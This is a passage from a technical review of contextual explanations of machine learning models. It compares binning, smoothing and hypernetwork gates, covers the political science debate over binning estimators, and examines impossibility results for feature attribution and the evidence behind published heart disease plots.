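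Someone explaining a finished model rather than the data can query the model at any value of z and read off its slope without noise in the outcomes. More bins then always reduce the error, and the only limit on their number is how many slopes a reader can take in. The model may still have learned the wrong slopes from its 200 training cases, but binning does not affect that.

#### Several context variables

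With five bins per variable, two context variables produce 25 cells and three produce 125, so 200 cases average eight per cell with two variables and fewer than two with three. Suppose the analyst in the cosine example also divides a second variable into five bins, not knowing that it has no effect on the slope. The noise rises from 0.025 to 0.125 and the total error to 0.141, which is worse than using two bins of z alone. Even if a slope could be estimated in every cell, a third such variable would raise the noise to 0.625, which is more than the error of 0.5 from reporting a slope of zero for everybody.

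Coarser bins reduce noise but leave more variation within each cell. If the slope depends on d context variables, each split into B bins, the variation within cells is still proportional to 1/B², while the noise is now Bᵈ/n. The best number of bins per variable then grows only with n to the power 1/(d + 2), which is the fourth root for two variables and the fifth root for three. This slow growth is the strongest support for the view of Sristi and colleagues, whose housing example has two context variables. A hypernetwork can share information across the whole map instead of estimating each cell separately.

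### Smoothing over the context

An analyst can pool individual explanations without bins by sliding a window along z and, at each value, using only the cases inside the window. A window centred on a person's own z contains slopes both above and below that person's, so the differences largely cancel in the average. They cancel less for a person near the edge of a bin, because nearly all the other cases lie on one side.

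In the cosine example with 200 cases, a window of width 0.2 has an error of 0.027, while five bins of the same width have an error of 0.041. Widening the window to 0.4 reduces the error to 0.018. These figures include the ends of the range, where part of the window falls outside the data.

The analyst also has to decide what to smooth. In this example, the Shapley value of x is half of cos(πz)·x, because the interaction is split equally between x and z. Since x is as often positive as negative, these values average to zero at every z. Averaging their absolute values shows where x matters but not in which direction. To recover the direction, the analyst can fit a line to the Shapley values against x within each window, which gives half the true slope.

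Window width has the same role as bin width. At a width of 0.05, the error is 0.102, about the same as with 20 bins. A window that always covers the whole range gives a slope near zero for everybody, as a single bin would. Smoothing therefore removes the cut points, but the analyst still has to choose how much detail to show.

Other methods make this choice in less visible places:

- A generalized additive model, or GAM, fits smooth curves and penalises them for bending. The size of the penalty determines how quickly an effect can change.
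- In a contextual explanation network, a larger dictionary allows finer differences between contexts.
- In a hypernetwork, the number of units and the length of training limit how sharply a gate can change.

Sristi and colleagues used 1,000 hidden units for the heart disease gates and 10 in the mouse experiment with time as the context, after trying sizes between these two. In some artificial tests, their hypernetwork had no hidden layer. With a single numerical context, such a network can only raise or lower a gate steadily as the context value increases, so it could not open the gate for x at both ends of the cosine example and close it in the middle. Readers of their age plots would need to know these settings to judge whether a smooth curve reflects the patient data or the network's design.

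Yao and colleagues, who consider some restriction of this kind unavoidable, also describe a compromise between bins and smoothing. Mixed-effects models keep the groups but treat each group's coefficient as a deviation from a common value, and pull noisy estimates towards that value. With 20 bins in the cosine example, the best amount of pulling would lower the error from 0.101 to about 0.084. The gain is modest because the model ignores the order of the bins, so it doesn't use the similarity between neighbouring bins' slopes.

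### When bins are the better choice

Bins suit effects that change abruptly. For example, the slope of x might be 1 when z is below 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The table compares the errors for this rule with those for the gradual rule, again with 200 cases.

| Method | Gradual change | Abrupt change at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal bins | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Five equal bins | 0.041 | 0.225 |
| Six equal bins | 0.041 | 0.030 |
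| Window of width 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.094 |
| Window of width 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.148 |

Two bins describe the abrupt rule perfectly apart from noise if the cut between them is at the boundary, whereas a window blurs the boundary. Five and six bins work equally well for the gradual rule, but five are far worse than six for the abrupt rule because the middle bin straddles the boundary and averages 1 and −1 to zero.

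Recursive partitioning can find the boundary from the data. It also improves the bins when the change is gradual. Given the true slopes in the cosine example, the algorithm would first cut at 0.5 and then near 0.3 and 0.7, making the bins narrower in the middle, where the slope changes fastest. These four bins have an error of 0.041, comparable to that of five or six bins of equal width. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the slopes, so it will place some cuts badly.

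When an effect changes gradually, even well-placed cuts can only approximate it in steps, so GRANITE may need many regions. To limit their number, Herbinger and colleagues suggest using regions only for abrupt changes. In an artificial example, the model is x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂ when x₃ is at least 0 and −x₁ + 0.7x₁x₄ otherwise. If GRANITE is allowed to leave interactions between pairs of features within regions, it splits once, at x₃ = 0. A two-dimensional plot for each region then shows how the effect of x₁ changes gradually with x₂ or x₄. Otherwise, GRANITE would also have to split x₂ and x₄.

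When a decision applies to a whole group, the group average is the quantity of interest. If a clinic measures x only in patients with z below 0.5, then 0.64 is the correct average slope for the patients it measures. The slope varies from 1 to 0 within this group, but that matters only if the clinic could treat its members differently. People can also remember and check a statement about two or three groups, which is difficult with a curve and nearly impossible with a function of several variables.

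Bins also show where data is missing, because a bin without cases has no slope. A hypernetwork returns a gate for every age, which Sristi and colleagues count as an advantage, but for an age far from any in the training data, the gate depends more on the network's design than on evidence.

### The binning estimator in political science

Political scientists have debated the same choice since Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019), in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models*, criticised the standard way of testing whether an effect depends on a context. Researchers usually fit

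y = a + bx + cz + d·xz

In this model, the slope of x is b + dz, so it can only change at a constant rate as z increases. The critics re-examined 46 such interactions from 22 articles in leading journals and found a roughly linear change in only about 48% of them. When they dropped the assumption of a constant rate, they could no longer establish a difference in slope between typical low and typical high values of the context in about 70% of the interactions. Some of these interactions may still be real, because estimates from part of the data are noisier and so miss more real differences.

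Their binning estimator divides the cases into three equal-sized groups by context value. In each group, it fits the equation above and estimates the slope of x at the group's median context value. The analyst plots these three slopes over the straight line from the standard model. If they lie far from the line, the slope does not change at a constant rate with the context. In a simulation with 200 cases and a slope of −5 + 2z², where z ranges from −3 to 3, the standard model showed almost no interaction. The three groups correctly showed positive, negative and positive effects, in that order.

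This design is more informative than plain averages. In the cosine example, it reports a slope of 0 for the middle third as an estimate for z = 0.5, which is correct. The line fitted within that group runs from about 0.51 to −0.51, very close to the truth. But the usual plot omits this line, so a reader may still conclude that x does not matter for the middle group.

For finer detail, Hainmueller and colleagues recommended a kernel estimator, which fits the equation around each value of the context and gives nearby cases more weight. Cross-validation determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. The result is a varying-coefficient model. The simpler binning estimator became more popular. All three articles in the *American Journal of Political Science* that applied these tools in 2024 used only bins, according to the blog Data Colada.

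#### Curved effects and correlated features

In that post, Uri Simonsohn argued that researchers should not use the binning estimator on observational data. It reports only three points, and when the standard model is correct, its confidence intervals are about 10% wider than those of a GAM. More seriously, it can find interactions that do not exist when x and z are correlated and the effect of x or z is curved. Simonsohn simulated 300 scenarios with curved effects and no interaction, and in several of them the binning estimator found one more than 70% of the time. According to his article *Interacting With Curves*, the standard model's false-positive rate can be even higher, up to 100%. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) had already traced some puzzling interactions in large experiments to curved effects combined with correlated variables.

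*Dear Political Scientists* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives the example of a committee that rates applicants for a doctoral programme. The professors look only at the score on an entrance test, the GRE, and submit its logarithm as their rating. An extra point therefore raises the rating less for applicants whose scores are already high. Applicants with more research experience also tend to have higher scores, with an average of 676 in the most experienced third and 413 in the least experienced third. The binning estimator therefore shows the effect of a GRE point falling from 0.0025 to 0.0018 rating points as experience rises. The head of department would conclude that the committee had considered research experience, which it never saw. If experience and scores were negatively correlated, the same rating rule would produce the opposite trend.

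Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)*, replied that such a trend is real. They aim to estimate the average slope among people with a given context value, which they call the conditional marginal effect. One of Simonsohn's simulations uses y = x² − 0.5x, where x and the context z have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The slope at a given x is 2x − 0.5. People with context z have an average x of z/2, so their average slope is z − 0.5, which rises with z. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, the kernel estimator recovered this line well.

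They concede that bins are crude and biased, and describe the binning estimator as a kernel estimator with a very wide window. They still recommend it for diagnosis, but not for the final estimate. For the final estimate, they suggest the kernel estimator in experiments. In observational studies, they prefer lasso-based methods for up to about 5,000 cases and more flexible machine learning for larger samples.

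The two sides would therefore still disagree if the bins were infinitely narrow. The same rising line would appear, because people with different values of z would still have different values of x. Simonsohn wants to compare slopes at the same x, where the slope does not depend on z.

The reply also criticises GAMs because their results depend on the value at which the analyst holds x. In its example, the slope is −z² at x = 0 and 1 − z² at x = 0.5, while the average slope is z − z². The first two curves differ only in height, which weakens the objection because both give the same answer to Simonsohn's question of how the slope changes with z.

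#### Two questions about context

Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, shows that both quantities are valid but answer different questions. Suppose extreme temperatures harm health at an increasing rate, by the same rule for rich and poor, and the poor are exposed to more of them. The difference in average slopes measures how much more the poor would suffer if the whole country became hotter. Finding out whether the rich are better at sheltering from heat requires comparing rich and poor at the same exposure, where the difference in slopes is zero. Serrano-Serrat summarises this second comparison by averaging the differences in slope over the exposure levels of the whole population.

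The two measures agree if x is independent of the context or has a linear effect within each context. The cosine example meets both conditions, so its bins have no such ambiguity. In Simonsohn's simulation, which meets neither, moving from z = 0 to z = 1 changes the average slope by 1 but does not change the slope at equal x.

Serrano-Serrat adds that straight-line fits can miss both quantities when effects are curved, because they weight the slopes of different cases unequally. For y = x², a straight-line fit has a slope of twice the mean of x, plus a term that depends on how skewed x is. The simulation with 5,000 cases used normally distributed values, for which that term is zero, so its result may not hold for skewed values. If the values of x in some context followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average slope would be 2 but the fitted line would have a slope of 4, however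 narrow the window. Serrano-Serrat recommends fitting a model that allows curved effects, such as a GAM, and then calculating whichever quantity the question requires.

Readers of a smooth curve may also be tempted to check many context values and pick out those where the effect differs from zero. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, address this with a band meant to contain the whole curve with 95% probability. They resample the data many times, re-estimate the curve each time, and widen the band until it encloses 95% of the curves in full. In a study of how the threat of losing an election affects anger, ordinary intervals excluded zero for people whose partisan identity was above about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wider band excluded zero only above about 0.25.

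Simonsohn's objection also applies to methods that learn coefficients from context. If the head of department trained a contextual lasso with research experience as the context and the GRE score as the feature, the coefficient of the score would fall as experience rose. The model is linear in the score, so it can approximate part of the logarithm's curve only by changing the coefficient with experience. Adding the logarithm of the score as a feature would remove the trend. A nonlinear prediction model with contextual gates could learn the curve itself, but its training doesn't guarantee that it would do so instead of using the gates.

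## What makes a contextual explanation faithful

An explanation can be faithful to a model in one sense and unfaithful in another. Researchers apply three standards:

- The explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction.
- It correctly predicts how the model responds when a feature changes and the context stays the same.
- It matches the process that produced the data.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a stroke from two blood pressure readings, one from home and one from a clinic. The readings are almost identical, and the true risk rises with blood pressure at the same rate at every age. The model is linear, with coefficients that depend on age. By chance, training gave all the weight to the home reading for patients under 60 and to the clinic reading for those over 60. The predictions are accurate because either reading is enough. The table compares three explanations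 of this model.

| Explanation | Part of the computation? | Predicts the response? | Matches the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own coefficients at each age | Yes | Yes | No |
| Curves that an outside analyst plots by varying one reading at a time | No | Yes | No |
| "Blood pressure matters equally at every age" | No | Only if both readings change together | Yes |

An explanation can be part of a model's computation and still fail to predict how the output responds when an input changes. Suppose a model uses body weight both as a feature, with a coefficient of 3, and as context that sets the intercept. If the intercept falls by 3 for every extra kilogram, the two effects cancel, so changing the weight leaves the prediction the same even though the coefficient is in the formula.

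The right standard depends on the use. A bank that advises a refused applicant needs to know how its model responds. Sristi and colleagues made a claim about the process when they attributed their cholesterol gates to oestrogen. Al-Shedivat and colleagues base their case for contextual explanation networks on the computation, because explanations from LIME and similar methods play no part in the prediction.

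### What context adds

Amoukou and Brunel's objection to Shapley values amounts to demanding that inactive features receive no credit in a given context. Explanations that meet this demand work for small changes but can mislead for larger ones. Suppose a lender uses the lower of two credit scores, and an applicant has scores of 640 and 642. The second score is inactive, so the first gets all the credit. The applicant might conclude that raising the first score by 10 points would raise the score the lender uses by 10, but it would rise by only 2, because the lender would then use the second score. An explanation for this applicant should also give how far the first score can rise before the lender switches to the second.

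It is also reasonable to require that a feature's importance vary little among the people whom one explanation describes. The analyst has to check this in the model's behaviour, because a group average gives every member the same value. Gkolemis and colleagues check it with a heterogeneity score. In their bicycle example, the effect of the hour still differed considerably within regions.

Low variation within groups is not sufficient either, because very small groups have low variation automatically and scores based on lost accuracy can hide opposite effects. Requiring low variation is therefore useful only with a limit on the number of groups and a measure that shows the direction of effects.

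### Gaps in quality between subgroups

An explanation should also be accurate in each group, not just on average. Suppose a model's prediction is 2x for 90% of people and −2x for the other 10%, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The best single straight-line approximation to the model has a slope of 1.6.

| Group | Squared error of the line | Share of the model's variance explained |
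|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.16 | 96% |
| Minority | 12.96 | −224% |
| Everybody | 1.44 | 64% |

A negative share means the line is worse than giving everyone in the group the average prediction. The strongest argument for adding context here is that separate lines for the two groups would describe the model perfectly.

*The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how well simple explanatory models imitated a complex one on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, and found significant gaps between protected groups. Training the explanatory models to be robust across groups reduced the gaps in some settings. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) found that gaps were more likely when the model being explained was complex and highly nonlinear. This fits the example above,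 where one line has to describe two different rules. A contextual method closes the gap only if its context variables separate the groups.

Comparing groups by the share of variance explained can mislead. Suppose the predictions have a variance of 0.01 in one group and the explanation has a squared error of 0.02 there, while in another group the variance is 1 and the squared error is 0.2. The shares are −100% and 80%, although the squared error is ten times smaller in the first group. An analyst should therefore also report the error in the units of the prediction. Small groups also give noisy estimates, so the largest gap among many groups will tend to look larger than it is.

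### Contextual explanation networks and LIME

When LIME explains a contextual explanation network, LIME's coefficients should agree with those the network uses. Al-Shedivat and colleagues give a theorem for this when the outcome is binary. It assumes that the network's explanation is linear, that small changes in the context change the coefficients only slightly, and that LIME samples cases close to the one being explained and fits its linear model to the log-odds.

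The theorem as stated is weak because it shows only that the probability of an error larger than t falls to zero as t grows, which is true of almost any estimate. The proof contains a more useful argument. With one feature, LIME's coefficient is, apart from sampling noise, a weighted average of the network's coefficients in the sampled contexts. If the network's coefficient changes by at most L per unit of context and every sample lies within a distance r of the case, this average differs from the network's coefficient for the case by at most L × r. Sampling closer to the case therefore brings LIME's explanation closer to the network's.

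The proof also requires LIME to vary the features and the context independently, so the theorem does not cover the hospital data, where both consisted of the same variables. In such a case, the network's coefficient for a variable can differ from the slope of its prediction. LIME estimates that slope, so it better describes how the prediction responds when the variable changes, while the coefficient better describes how the network computed the prediction.

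Agreement between LIME and the contextual explanation would not show that either is meaningful. If the encoder predicts the outcome from the context and the coefficients only encode that prediction, LIME will still recover the same coefficients.

#### Noisy and incomplete features

LIME and the contextual network behaved differently when the features were poor. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, tested both on handwritten digits and film reviews. They trained an ordinary network on the clean images or texts, then used LIME to explain its predictions with a separate set of features, such as a reduced image or the topics of a review, to which they had added random noise. The contextual network received the clean image or text as context but applied its coefficients to the noisy features.

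The ordinary networks had error rates of 0.75% on digits and 13.2% on reviews. LIME's linear models matched these networks almost perfectly at every noise level, even when the features were nearly pure noise. By comparison, a single linear model trained on clean pixels misclassified 8% of the digits. The contextual network's errors increased with the noise. When the researchers removed random features instead of adding noise, the contextual network again became less accurate as it lost more features, but LIME did not.

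The experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues supports only the conclusion that a good fit is no evidence for LIME's weights. LIME fits a separate line for each case, and the line's constant term alone can reproduce the prediction. They conclude more broadly that explanations made after training can look convincing when they are meaningless. But the error rates do not show what weights LIME gave the noisy features. If those weights were near zero, LIME's explanation would be correct, because the ordinary network never used those features.

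The drop in the contextual network's accuracy is a useful warning, but such a drop is not guaranteed. The network also received the clean image, so it could have ignored the noisy features and remained accurate. The entropy penalty is meant to prevent this. A drop in accuracy therefore indicates that the network relies on its features, but stable accuracy does not show whether it does.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues report that the contextual network takes 0.05 milliseconds per explanation for digits, compared with 77 for LIME, but needs about 19% more training time.

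### An impossibility result for feature attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a reader can infer a model's response from a feature's score. Suppose a refused applicant wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The applicant sees only the score and applies some rule, such as "a positive score means the risk rises". Under the conditions below, any rule satisfies

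P(concludes "rises" when it rises) + P(concludes "falls" when it falls) ≤ 1

where each probability is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1, so no rule comes with a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.
- They are linear in a particular sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
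- The feature is continuous, and the comparison population includes values outside the small range that interests the applicant.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class, one that allows almost any behaviour near the case together with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients add up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained.

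The proof relies on the comparison population. If a model's predictions stay the same near the applicant but rise for people far away, the average prediction goes up. The applicant's score therefore goes down, although the model still responds to the applicant's changes exactly as before. Adjusting the distant predictions can give the same score to a model whose predictions rise near the applicant and one whose predictions fall there.

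#### What the theorem means for contextual methods

Comparing people only within their own region does not remove the problem, because the region still contains people outside the small range around the applicant, and the model may behave differently for them. Even a region without interactions can give misleading scores. Suppose the only feature, x, is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and the model predicts x² − x. At x = 1, the prediction is 0 and the average prediction is 0.75, so the Shapley value is −0.75, even though the slope there is 1 and raising x raises the prediction.

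Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under their conditions on the population, the score at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of models. For n = 2 and the population in the example, the share is 31%. GRANITE's regions, which aim to remove interactions, therefore make Shapley values easier to interpret, but the signs of those values still don't reliably show how the model responds.

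The theorem does not apply to linear models because they are not flexible enough. The contextual lasso is linear in its features once the context is fixed, so its coefficient correctly gives the response within that context. The theorem also does not apply to contextual gates followed by a nonlinear network, because the gates are not complete scores, but a gate is still not guaranteed to measure the response reliably. Nor does the theorem cover yes-or-no features such as the ALDH2 genotype, because they cannot vary over a small range.

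The experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether one could tell from the scores which direction raised the prediction, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

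The remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose a model's output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the reader wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random queries never raises a false alarm, and it detects the change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 for ten features. The curves that REPID and Effector plot within regions come from queries of this kind, so they suit questions about responses better than regional Shapley values do.

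*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result, showing that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together. For the stroke model, a joint score for the two readings would be the same at every age and would match both the process and the model.

### Practical tests and how they mislead

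#### Masking features within a context

An analyst can replace the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's error rises. This test, like the tests of R-LOCO, favours rankings based on lost accuracy. For a contextual explanation, the result also depends on where the replacement values come from.

Suppose feature A averages 0 in young people and 4 in old people, while feature B averages 0 in both groups. The groups are the same size, and both features have a variance of 1 within each group. The slope is 1 for A and 2 for B. The table shows how much the squared error rises among old people when the analyst replaces each feature with an average.

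| Replacement value | Rise for A | Rise for B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole population | 5 | 4 |
| Average of old people | 1 | 4 |

The ranking reverses when the group average is used instead of the population average. With the population average, A looks important mainly because old people differ from young people. Using the group average shows which feature distinguishes old people from one another. An explanation for old people could therefore pass the test with one average and fail it with the other.

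#### Shuffling the context

To test whether a model uses the context, an analyst can swap each case's context for another case's and keep the features unchanged. If the model's error does not rise, the context-dependent part of the explanation has little to do with the predictions. A rise is harder to interpret, because the context may predict the outcome directly.

In the earlier example of a misleading gate, the gate passes the context z to the prediction through an irrelevant feature x that is always close to 10. Shuffling the context raises the squared error from almost zero to 0.17, which could be mistaken for evidence that the importance of x depends on z. If x has a standard deviation of 0.1, shuffling x instead raises the error by less than 0.0001. Together, the two tests show that the predictions depend on the context but hardly on the differences in x.

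#### Data with a known answer

Researchers can generate data from a rule and check whether an explanation identifies the features that the rule uses in each context. But a trained model may have learned something other than the rule. In the stroke example, this test would penalise an explanation for correctly showing that the model does not use the clinic reading for patients under 60.

An explanation of how a model responds to a feature can be checked against the model's own predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues obtained the correct answers by making 20 copies of each case, changing one feature across the copies and recording the predictions. This method also works on real data, where nobody knows the true rule. It still requires choosing how far to vary the feature, because an explanation may be right about changes of 1% and wrong about changes of 20%.

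#### Training again with another seed

An explanation may still be faithful if training the network again with a different seed, which sets its random starting values, produces a different explanation. A stroke model trained with a second seed might use the clinic reading below age 60 and the home reading above it, and its coefficients would correctly describe that model. The disagreement shows only that the coefficients are poor evidence about blood pressure.

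Agreement between retrained versions of a model can also mislead, because they may all learn the same shortcut from the context. Before retraining, analysts should repeat the explanation on one fixed model to measure the randomness of the explanation method. They should also compare predictions or full coefficients, because contextual weights alone are ambiguous.

### Evaluation criteria in a 2026 review

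In a July 2026 review, Yao and colleagues propose four measures for models that adapt to context. For each measure, there is a simple case where a good score gives little information about the explanation.

| Measure | Definition | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional risk | Average error among cases with a given context | A network that predicts from the context alone can have a low error everywhere |
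| Adaptation efficiency | Fall in error in a context after the model has seen k examples from it | The model may have learned only the average outcome in that context |
| Routing stability | Average change in the gates, region or coefficients after a change in context that should not matter | A model that ignores the context has a perfect score |
| Robustness score | Largest rise in error over a chosen set of shifts in the contexts | A model that is equally inaccurate in every context shows no rise |

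These measures assess the predictor, which has to work before its explanation can be useful. Routing stability comes closest to assessing the explanation, but rescaling a model's contextual weights can change the stability score without changing any prediction.

For explanations of a finished model, the review recommends reporting the cases and contexts, the definition of the neighbourhood, the quality of the local fit, and its sensitivity to seeds and reference values. Yao and colleagues also suggest reporting coverage, the share of test cases for which the local fit is acceptable. Breaking coverage down by subgroup would reveal the gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues found. The LIME experiment is a reason not to rely on fit alone, so the review also recommends tests that remove features or change the inputs.

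The review also links the error in a context-dependent coefficient to the amount of data near that context. The squared error is, up to a constant, at most

σ²/N + δ²ᵅ + λ²

where σ² is the noise variance, N the effective number of nearby cases, δ the width of the neighbourhood, α a measure of how smoothly the coefficient changes, and λ the strength of the penalty. The first two terms express the same trade-off as the choice of bin width. The printed definition of N contains a slip: it adds up weights that already sum to 1, so N would always be 1. The usual definition, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 100 for 100 equally weighted cases.

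This kind of error can be low only if the coefficients are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely. According to Yao and colleagues, theory gives conditions under which certain penalised methods recover both the regions and the coefficients within them. Theory also provides confidence intervals for smooth coefficients based on splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces. Identifiability is still only partly understood for coefficients that a neural network computes from the context. This gap matters most for claims about the process that produced the data.

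## Reading a contextual explanation

A typical contextual plot has age on the horizontal axis and one importance curve per feature. Reading the plot vertically, at a single age, gives a ranking of the features for people of that age, which could help a clinic choose tests for 60-year-old patients. Reading it horizontally shows how one feature's importance changes with age, and might show when cholesterol begins to matter. Whether the heights can be compared depends on what the curves measure and on whether the plot is read vertically or horizontally.

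| Height of the curve | Comparing features at one age | Comparing ages for one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in original units | Only if the features share a unit, or after multiplying by each feature's spread | Yes |
| Gate | No | Yes if the prediction model is linear, otherwise not reliably |
| Rise in error after shuffling the feature among people of that age | Yes | Yes, as lost accuracy but not as strength of effect |
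| Average absolute Shapley value | Yes | Only with the same comparison population |

Blood pressure can matter more than cholesterol even if its gate is 0.4 and cholesterol's is 0.9, because the prediction model may give blood pressure a much larger coefficient.

Readers can also compare all the features between two contexts at once. In a second experiment with mice, Sristi and colleagues used the flavour of the food pellet as the context. The neurons' gates had a correlation of 0.4 between sweet and bitter pellets and 0.7 between sweet and regular ones. They conclude that the neurons encode success differently for different flavours. To judge this conclusion, readers would also need the correlation between two models trained on the same flavour, since retraining alone can change which gates open.

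### Equal effects, unequal importance

Importance can differ between two groups even though the feature has the same effect in both. Suppose the outcome is 2x plus noise with a variance of 1. The share of the outcome's variance that x explains is

(slope² × variance of x) / (slope² × variance of x + noise variance)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x | 1 | 0.04 |
| Change in the outcome per unit of x | 2 | 2 |
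| Share of variance explained | 80% | 14% |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling x | 8 | 0.32 |
| Best on–off gate, if an open gate costs 0.2 | Open | Closed |

Raising anyone's x by one unit raises the outcome by 2 in both groups. The gate still closes in group B because opening it would lower the squared error by only 0.16, less than the penalty. A reader might wrongly conclude from the closed gate that x has no effect in group B.

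A feature can also explain the same share of the variance in two groups where its effect differs. In a group where the slope is 1 and x has a variance of 4, x also explains 80%, although its effect is half as strong as in group A. The share depends on noise too. If the noise variance in group A were 16, x would explain only 20%.

The spread of a feature often depends on who is in the data. In a clinic that admits only people with high cholesterol, cholesterol hardly distinguishes one patient from another. This fact helps the clinic decide which tests to run, but it doesn't mean that lowering cholesterol would be pointless. Printing each group's slope and spread next to the importance would let readers see whether a feature has low importance because it varies little within the group or because the model's output barely changes with it.

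### Different patients or different relationships

Slopes can also differ between groups that follow the same rule. If the effect of x is curved and x is typically higher in one hospital than in another, straight-line regressions will give the two hospitals different slopes, as happened with the GRE scores of more and less experienced applicants.

In *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings*, Max Behrens and colleagues call this case-mix heterogeneity. They call it contextual heterogeneity when comparable patients need different regressions in different places, for instance because the hospitals treat patients or measure variables differently. An analyst can handle case mix by modelling the curve and adjusting for who enrolled, but contextual differences may require separate models.

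To distinguish case mix from context, the researchers compare the hospitals' local regressions at the same patient profile. The average of these regressions is the shared relationship, and each hospital's deviation from it is the contextual part. They applied this method to 300 observations from two centres in the lung disease trial, using 38 measurements to predict a score for the disease's impact on patients. Across individual observations, position on the shared relationship accounted for about 63% of the variance in the fitted scores and context for about 41%, with a small negative overlap. But in the difference between the centres' averages, case mix contributed 0.24% of the total variance and context 18.6%. When the researchers shuffled the centre labels, the contextual figure averaged only 1.4%.

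The two centres therefore enrolled patients who were similar on the 38 measurements, but the measurements predicted the score differently at each centre. An unrecorded characteristic that differs between the centres would produce the same result, as Behrens and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs patients with similar profiles at both centres, because otherwise it compares one centre's data with an extrapolation from the other's.

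### How much the heart disease plots can support

Sristi and colleagues claim that cholesterol becomes relevant at around age 50 in men and past 70 in women, but they do not state how many patients this is based on. Their source, the UCI Machine Learning Repository, lists 303, which matches the number of Cleveland Clinic records in *Heart Disease Databases* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1988). These records cover 206 men and 97 women. Only five of the women were over 70, and none of them had heart disease.

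The records are public, so anyone can compare the average cholesterol of patients with and without the disease. The table compares these averages in milligrams per decilitre, with approximate 95% intervals. The intervals are only a rough guide because the women's age bands follow the distribution of cases.

| Group | Without disease | With disease | Average cholesterol without | Average cholesterol with | Difference |
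|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 38 | 25 | 235 | 235 | 0 (−23 to 23) |
| Men of 50 and over | 54 | 89 | 230 | 249 | 20 (6 to 33) |
| Women under 55 | 38 | 2 | | | Too few cases |
| Women of 55 to 66 | 24 | 23 | 287 | 272 | −15 (−50 to 21) |
| Women of 67 to 76 | 10 | 0 | | | No cases |

The claim about men has some support. Cholesterol was higher in older men with the disease than in older men without it, and there was no such difference in younger men. But the change in this difference between the age groups is uncertain, with an interval from −7 to 46, so the data from these patients are not enough to establish that cholesterol becomes more relevant at 50.

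The data don't support the claim about women over 70. They include no woman over 66 with heart disease, so they can't show whether cholesterol distinguishes sick from healthy women at that age. The hormonal explanation also fits poorly. Menopause usually comes at around 50, so the loss of oestrogen's protection should already be visible between 55 and 66. In that age range, the women with heart disease had slightly lower cholesterol on average, although the interval for the difference is wide enough to include one as large as that in older men.

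These averages consider cholesterol alone, while a gate reflects what cholesterol adds to ten other measurements. The gate may also reflect the direct effect of age. Even with more patients, the plots would not show when to start monitoring cholesterol, because the outcome is whether a blood vessel was narrowed by more than half at the time of the examination, not whether the patient later became ill, and the patients at 50 and at 70 are different people.

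### Contexts without data

Where there are no cases, the curve comes from the network's design. In the hypernetwork of Sristi and colleagues, the final sigmoid turns any number v into a gate of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Suppose the network has learned v = −2 at age 60 and v = −1 at 65, and v continues in a straight line beyond that.

| Age | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

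The gate opens past age 70, although none of the patients are that old. A network that levels off after 65 would fit the same patients equally well and keep the gate at 0.27. The rise in the women's cholesterol curve could have arisen the same way, but the published plots are not enough to confirm this.

Retraining the model on resampled patients gives a band around the curve, but the band may be too narrow where data are missing. The Cleveland records contain no woman over 66 with heart disease, so no resample can contain one either. If all the retrained networks extend the trend in the same way, the band will be narrow there even though no data support the curve.

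Estimating an effect in a gap between observed ages is usually safer than estimating it beyond the observed range, unless the effect changes abruptly within the gap. With several context variables, a combination of values can be missing from the data even when each value is common on its own. Analysts can show where data are missing by printing the number of cases along the axis, separately for men and women, and ending each curve where there are no more cases.

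### Small groups and many comparisons

The uncertainty of a slope depends on the size of the group and the spread of the feature. Its standard error is roughly

√(noise variance / (number of cases × variance of x))

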